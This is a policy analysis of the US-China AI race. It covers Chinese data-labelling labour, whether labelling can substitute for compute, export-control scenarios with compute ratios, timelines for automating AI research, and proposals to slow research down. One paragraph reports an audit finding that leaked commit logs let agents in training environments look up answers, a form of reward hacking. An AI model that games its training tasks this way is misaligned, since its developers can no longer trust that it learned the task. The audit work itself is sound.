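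For one set of tests, Mercor hired 256 former consultants, bankers and corporate lawyers with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. Each spent five to ten days building simulated companies for AI agents to work in (Dagher, 2026, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*).

These contractors have little job security either. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows an American writer who lost work to AI and joined a Mercor project, which stopped two days after she started. Pay varies widely around the world. Researchers at the Australian centre ADM+S found that rare specialist tasks in rich countries paid A$400 to A$800 an hour, while many people doing general labelling earned A$6 a day or less. American labs can therefore hire cheap labour abroad for simple work, so China's low wages are not a unique advantage.

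Chinese labs also use American data suppliers. Forbes estimates that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with them. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces that estimate to two entrepreneurs who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, which is weak evidence for the exact sum. ChinaTalk has named nine American companies in connection with work for Chinese labs, and data it reviewed indicated that Mercor sold software engineering tasks to Alibaba. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027, partly to win more Chinese customers.

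The Forbes estimate is hard to reconcile with that of Z Finance, which puts China's whole budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or at most $280 million. The two estimates probably cover different kinds of data. Both are far below the billions of dollars that Dagher says labs spend each year on simulated workplaces alone.

### Do more graduates mean better data?

China can hire educated people cheaply. Youth unemployment was 17.9 percent in July 2026, so many graduates need the income. Tasks on Siriser or Xpert pay about $5 to $23 an hour if each takes three hours. The advertisement through which the American writer found Mercor offered at least $45 an hour.

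Labellers with degrees may still lack professional expertise. China Daily (2025) describes a 23-year-old finance graduate in Shenzhen whose job is to teach a model to reason like a specialist. A recent graduate can check a calculation or write a textbook answer, but probably knows much less than Mercor's bankers about why deals go wrong. China also has many experienced professionals, and Siriser and Xpert are trying to reach them.

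Keeping quality high while producing more data may be harder than finding experts. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that this was the main bottleneck. Bad data can make a model worse and waste the chip time spent on training it, and chip time is what a Chinese lab can least spare. The dormitory answers suggest that cheap labour can lower quality, because each contractor in the chain profits from paying less for the work.

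Tasks with automatic checks can be faulty too. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the practice environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the logs of past code changes, where an agent may learn to look up the answer instead of solving the problem. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking support to audit Chinese labs' tasks, so they have a reason to stress the problem. American tests have similar faults. OpenAI stopped using a well-known programming benchmark after a check of 138 problems found serious flaws in 59.4 percent.

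Chinese data suppliers are improving. UniPat, founded by a former member of Alibaba's Qwen team, has turned the judgement of doctors, lawyers and financial experts into 3,213 test cases with an average of about 22 scoring criteria each. The technology publication 硅星人 estimates that China's data market is six months to a year behind America's. Nathan Lambert, who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in spring 2026, saw a wider gap and found "almost no data industry" comparable to America's.

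For now, some of China's best-qualified labellers are its AI researchers. According to a source quoted by 硅星人, nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek do work related to data, and a team waiting for chips may spend the time labelling. This is the most direct case of labour substituting for compute, but it takes up the time of researchers who could be designing experiments if they had the chips to run them.

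### What AI takes over

Automation has already reached the poorest workers. 端傳媒 reports that labelling jobs left the county towns as models improved. Training models to program requires few human markers, because a computer can check the code. Labs also reword the human-made examples they buy to produce more of them, so 100,000 examples may become 300,000.

Models now also write training data and judge other models' attempts. Mercor's chief executive has said that the company spends more on AI tokens than on its own staff. Z Finance reports that many small suppliers at the bottom of the Chinese market sell almost only AI-written data that a person has glanced at. A lab with a good model could produce such data itself.

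Where a model can judge as well as a person, relatively few chips could replace even a very large workforce of labellers. On the assumptions used earlier for AI researchers, an H20 running a model with 100 billion weights reads about 740 tokens a second, or 640 attempts of 100,000 tokens each in a day. If a person needed an hour to judge each attempt and worked eight hours a day, one chip would do the work of 80 people. About 1,750 H20s could then replace all 140,000 labellers in the seven cities. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 1.5 million H20s.

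People are still needed where no model can judge reliably, or where nobody has recorded the information. Medical decisions, for example, depend on experience that doctors rarely write down in full. Robots need data about movement and touch that barely exists online. *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Chinese companies are using large numbers of people to collect this data with sensors and head-mounted cameras. The new labelling pilots include AI in robots, according to *China to expand data-labeling pilots to 32 more cities* (MLex, 2026). China's large workforce and many factories could be an advantage, but mainly for building robots. They would help automate AI research only if AI must learn in the physical world, as some Chinese scientists think.

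### Can labellers stand in for chips?

Good solutions written by China's data labellers save compute, as a teacher model's answers do. The practice tasks they write use compute, because a model has to attempt each one many times. As labs move from buying solutions to buying tasks, the labellers' work increasingly adds to the demand for chips instead of reducing it.

Solutions written by experts could partly replace those that Chinese labs get from American models. Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with Claude to three of these labs. If experts wrote that many answers at 100 yuan each, the lowest usual rate on Siriser and Xpert, the bill would be 1.6 billion yuan, about as much as Z Finance's estimate of the whole Chinese budget for advanced data. At three hours an answer, 24,000 people would need a year to write them. China has enough graduates for that, and a lab could do without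 many of the exchanges. But few people could write a 10,000-token solution in three hours, so matching Claude's longer answers would take much more work.

The closest thing to direct evidence of what expert work achieves comes from Mercor, whose specialists prepared 1,928 tasks for further training of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. After this training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on a separate test rose from 16 to 27 percent, a large gain from so few tasks. But Mercor sells such tasks, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The result also does not show how much the model would have gained from the same amount of extra training on other data, or how much more compute would have produced an equal improvement.

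No public study seems to have compared labelling with compute in that way for any Chinese model, or isolated what the labelling bases contribute. The available evidence suggests that skilled labellers can make the later stages of training noticeably more efficient, perhaps enough to matter in a particular field. But they cannot replace the compute needed to run copies of an AI researcher, and they do little to reduce the compute needed for experiments. American labs can buy the same kind of expertise, and so far appear to be buying more of it.

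## How long would a compute advantage last under different US policies?

Strict export controls could give the United States 12 times as much compute as China in 2027. By 2030 the ratio could be as high as 17 or as low as 5, depending mostly on how many chips China can make. If Chinese companies could rent American chips instead, the lead would be smaller in 2027 and shrink by 2030. The value of a lead that may last only a few years depends on how soon AI takes over AI research and how fast progress is after that.

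### A decisive advantage or a gradual one

According to Rhodium Group, the American dispute over export controls comes down to whether fully automated AI research would give the leading country a decisive advantage or whether its effects would arrive gradually.

If the advantage is decisive, the lead in compute only has to last until AI research is automated. Suppose American labs automate their research in 2027, with 12 times China's compute. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.75, they would progress about 6.4 times as fast as Chinese labs with equally good models. If their progress also began to accelerate without more chips, they could keep widening their lead. China might then be unable to catch up, even if it made plenty of its own chips five years later.

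If the effects are gradual, a few extra years of lead are worth much less. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a 12-to-1 lead in research effort is worth about 27 months of progress in methods, and a 5-to-1 lead about 18 months. China could therefore recover about nine months just by making enough chips to narrow the lead from 12-to-1 to 5-to-1, and copying would shorten both leads. The drawbacks of controls, such as lost sales and a stronger Huawei, would also have more time to build up.

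### Renting chips or enforcing the rules

Rhodium Group compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies. In its first scenario, President Trump makes a deal with China that lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the government enforces its rules on remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. The last column of the table applies Greenblatt's exponent to the 2030 ratios.

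| US policy | Growth of Chinese chip production | Compute ratio in 2027 | Compute ratio in 2030 | US research speed relative to China's in 2030, under full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental through American companies | Slow | 7 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Rental through American companies | Fast | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Strict enforcement | Slow | 12 | 17 | 8.4 |
| Strict enforcement | Fast | 12 | 5 | 3.3 |

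American policy matters most if Chinese production grows slowly. In that case, strict enforcement raises the 2030 ratio from 5 to 17. If production grows fast, strict enforcement raises it only from 3 to 5.

Critics of export controls would object that strict enforcement makes fast growth in Chinese chipmaking more likely, because it leaves Chinese companies with no alternative to Chinese chips. If China expands quickly under strict enforcement but slowly when it can rent, the ratio in 2030 is 5 under either policy. The United States would still have had a larger lead in 2027 under strict enforcement, so strict enforcement would be the worse choice only if the lost revenue or the risk of conflict outweighed that temporary lead.

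If Chinese companies rent their compute from American cloud companies, the US government could reduce China's compute at once by ordering those companies to cut them off. The ratios don't reflect this advantage. But the government would have to act before the Chinese customers had trained an important model, because they would keep whatever they had already trained. The rental ratios may also overstate the American advantage, since a chip in an American data centre could count for both countries if a Chinese company rents it.

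Both scenarios depend on closing the illegal and unregulated routes, which will be hard. The value of the servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. The figures differ because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. Many servers are legal to sell to China, but Nanos and colleagues point out that those arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests that many contain AI chips.

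Enforcement also depends on politics. The Commerce Department reportedly delayed action against Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, for months. It did not restrict exports to Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia until late November 2026. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between its two scenarios, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers disagree. Under such a policy, China would continue to pursue self-reliance, and the United States would get neither the full revenue from sales nor the full lead from controls.

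### Why the date matters

The AI Futures Project wants much stricter controls, but conceded in 2025 that China would be in a strong position if AI research took off in the 2030s instead of 2027 or 2028. By then China could have many more of its own chips, and its advantage in electricity would matter more.

The group thought stronger enforcement could delay Chinese chip independence by several years. With mediocre enforcement, China might make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s, and the group expected America's lead to fall almost to zero by 2030. With strong enforcement that also covered chipmaking equipment and components, that might not happen until the late 2030s, and the group expected the lead to last until at least 2035. Rhodium Group's more recent estimates are less extreme, with the United States still having three times as much compute as China in 2030 even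 if rental is combined with fast Chinese production.

Forecasts of full automation fall on both sides of that date. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect it by 2028, while METR's simple forecast is that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. Rules on selling and renting chips limit the compute China can get now, so they are most useful if full automation comes by 2028. If it comes in the 2030s, controls on chipmaking equipment matter more, because by then China's compute will depend mainly on its own factories. A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would extend equipment controls to all Chinese buyers of immersion lithography machines, the older type that SMIC uses for its most advanced chips.

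If AI takes longer to be able to do most of the research, that could also be a reason to relax controls. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that restricting high-end chips makes less sense if progress comes mainly from useful applications and the leading models have become hard to tell apart. It cites Zhipu's GLM-5 as a good coding model that relies entirely on Chinese chips. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is evidence that the leading models are still pulling away. Even so, a two-year advantage in compute is worth little if it ends long before AI can do most of the research.

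### How much longer could the lead become?

In May 2026, Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped Chinese companies from smuggling American chips, renting them overseas and distilling American models. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China doesn't match them until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the gaps in the rules remain, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Chinese companies use imported and rented American chips at home, which lets them export older chips and cheap models worldwide.

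Anthropic's weakest assumption is probably that Chinese chipmaking will stay far behind. It relies on a forecast that Huawei's output would shrink relative to Nvidia's in 2027, but Huawei has since brought its next chip forward. Rhodium Group estimates that fast growth in Chinese production would reduce the compute ratio to 5 by 2030, even with strict enforcement.

Doubling the ratio of US to Chinese compute would add only about four months to the US lead if effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate assumed in the rough calculation for distillation. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the ratio, from 6 to 12. That would extend an eight-month lead to about a year, the bottom of Anthropic's range. To reach two years, the United States would also have to stop most distillation, gain a far bigger advantage in compute, or automate research well enough to speed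 up its own progress.

IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case. It puts the current lead at eight months and estimates that ending distillation would add about seven, so better controls on chips and equipment would have to add more than nine. IFP says only that these controls could add "several months", by raising the compute ratio from 10 to well over 100. By the ninefold rule, that increase would add more than a year, so a lead of over two years is possible.

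But a compute ratio of 100 to 1 is about six times the highest figure in Rhodium Group's scenarios. Export controls cannot remove the chips China already has, and Chinese factories will keep making more. The months gained from different policies also overlap, because a lab with fewer chips learns less from distillation.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants to sell chips to China to keep it dependent on American technology. His weakest assumption is that Beijing would accept this dependence. Beijing banned purchases of the H20, and Chinese customs officials held up the H200.

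Chinese companies want American chips. Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called their effect "huge, really huge" and dismissed the concern that imports would slow China's own chipmakers. If the executive is right, sales would help Chinese labs without weakening Huawei. Emily Harding of CSIS said in November some American policymakers felt misled by the claim that sales would hold back Chinese industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny* (2026).

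Paul Triolo, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology policy, agrees with Huang that controls speed up self-reliance, but is more worried about war. In *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025), he warns that either government might attack the other's data centres if it thought its rival was about to reach AGI. TSMC makes most American AI chips in Taiwan, so Beijing might also act against the island when it otherwise would not. He argues that the controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars and prevented China and the United States from agreeing on safety rules.

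Controls have probably sped up China's chip effort, but they didn't start it. China set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the industry by 2030. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a congressional committee in April 2026 that two rounds of American restrictions then sharply accelerated the effort. Chinese chips made up almost 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more. The Chinese share could have risen simply because American chips were missing, so it is weak evidence that China has more compute than it would have had without controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that controls alone will largely fail to slow China.

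The danger of war is harder to judge because it depends on leaders in Beijing believing that the first country to automate AI research would win. Chan says that reaching AGI is not their goal, but they could change their minds if American progress suddenly sped up. A long American lead might therefore be most dangerous if progress speeds up, which is also when the lead would be most valuable.

Triolo proposes regular talks between the two governments, a new international safety process that includes China, and more open publication of model weights. The United States could also build trust by relaxing its controls on chips for inference. That would be a much bigger concession now than it seemed in 2025, because the same chips can run automated AI researchers. Anthropic, by contrast, thinks China is most likely to cooperate on safety if the United States has a large lead. The two governments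 already have an official dialogue on AI, so controls have not ruled out talks. However, IFP still lists joint safety guidelines as something for them to develop.

### Slowing down without falling behind

A large compute lead could also let the United States slow its research for safety reasons. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools to "pace" AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up.

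IFP would limit only the kinds of automated research that pass a danger threshold, and encourage companies to move the chips and staff from that research to safety work or to deploying existing AI more widely. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. Parrack means something broader, such as a cap on the compute that labs use for research while they keep selling AI to customers.

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow its research because its main advantage is compute, rather than its models' lead of a few months. An American lab could use some of its chips to match Chinese research and put the rest into safety and security. It might not lose much time, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, although a slower lab might not have avoided these setbacks. Slower research would also give labs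 time to protect their models from theft.

The United States would also have far more compute left for other work. Suppose China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9. If China uses half a unit for research and American labs together use the same amount, China has half a unit left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much. If five rival American companies each used half a unit, the United States would have 6.5 units left, or 13 times as much.

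Parrack considers three ways the plan could go wrong, one of which is that China might pool its compute while American companies stayed separate. By Pilz and Khan's figures, a merged Chinese project would have about half as much compute as the average leading American developer, so that developer could give up about half of its research compute before falling behind.

Export controls might also fail while the United States was holding back. In Rhodium Group's worst case, the national compute ratio falls from 9-to-1 to 3-to-1. If Parrack's 3.5-to-1 gap between leading labs shrank in proportion, the American lab would have only about 1.2 times as much compute as the Chinese one, leaving it almost no room to slow down.

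The third danger is that the United States could lose its lead without noticing. No outside group seems to have the kind of access to a Chinese lab that METR had at Anthropic. A government could compare Chinese models with American ones as they are released, but by then a lab with automated research might be far ahead of its released models.

Those who want to slow down have a strong reason to support export controls. Rhodium Group, citing Amodei's November essay on principles for AI legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that if automated research is dangerous enough to need a speed limit, the United States can accept one only if China slows down too. Parrack's figures suggest that the United States could already manage a fairly small slowdown, provided its compute lead lasts. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) agrees that America can slow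 down, but calls for a serious effort to secure the same restraint from China. Export controls can limit what Chinese labs can do without any agreement, but they can't stop those labs from using their remaining chips for the most dangerous kinds of research.

### The races China says it is running

Beijing's published plans put more weight on using AI than on reaching AGI first. The government's "AI Plus" programme aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, science, education and public services. It targets adoption of AI agents and smart devices above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030, according to Meta-Guide's *China’s accelerated rise in AI power and global competition*. The latest Five-Year Plan also calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome foreign controls, especially on chips.

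Chan argues that China is competing on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI, partly because it lacks the compute to win a race to build the best model. Developers download Chinese models from Hugging Face more often than American ones, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies still lead in self-driving cars and make some of the best models for robots, but Chan thinks they may struggle to manufacture on the same scale.

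These other races still require chips, because a factory or hospital that uses AI agents needs inference compute. China's exports of free models are less constrained, because foreign customers can run them on their own hardware. An American company that uses Qwen adds to China's influence without using any of China's chips.

Chan's argument is strongest if the effects of automated research arrive gradually. China could then gain more from using slightly older models well than from owning the best one. If the advantage is decisive, the leader could use better AI to catch up in manufacturing and robotics too, though it would still have to build the factories. Anthropic also accepts that China could win on adoption and low prices while its models remained behind. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* concludes that the United States needs to combine its demand and production with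 those of its allies, because it cannot alone match the scale China gets from its huge factories and protected home market.

### What to look for by 2028

IFP expects Chinese organisations to have wide access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of 2026. The trends that scaling01 fitted give a date of March 2027. If no Chinese model reaches that level until well into 2027, the lag is probably growing. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports CNBC's forecast that limits on chips and distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

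The longer-term positions also lead to different expectations for 2028.

| Position | What its supporters should expect by 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten controls | Chinese models fall at least a year behind under strict enforcement | The lag stays below nine months although smuggling, rental and distillation have fallen sharply |
| Sell chips to keep China dependent | Chinese companies keep buying American chips, and Huawei grows more slowly | Huawei grows just as fast while Chinese labs use American chips to catch up |
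| Relax controls and negotiate | Under strict controls, Chinese chip output rises quickly and safety talks stall | Chinese output stays low, or the two countries agree on safety rules while the controls remain |
| Slow American research | American labs limit their research and stay ahead | Chinese models catch up while the United States still has several times more compute |
| Compete on use | China leads in industrial AI and robots with models that remain behind | A shortage of inference compute holds back Chinese adoption |

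An inconsistent US policy would make these results hard to interpret. If the government restricted rental but allowed some chip sales, supporters of each policy could blame a bad outcome on the other. Effects will also take time to appear, because Chinese labs will still have the chips they bought earlier.

Chinese production will be easier to interpret. Chan cites reports that SMIC and other Chinese chipmakers aim to make five times as many advanced chips within one or two years, so it should be clear by April 2028 whether they have succeeded. The supply of high-bandwidth memory matters even more. If CXMT reaches the 100,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects in 2028, Rhodium Group's ratio of 5 to 1 in 2030 will look more likely than 17 to 1, even with strict enforcement.
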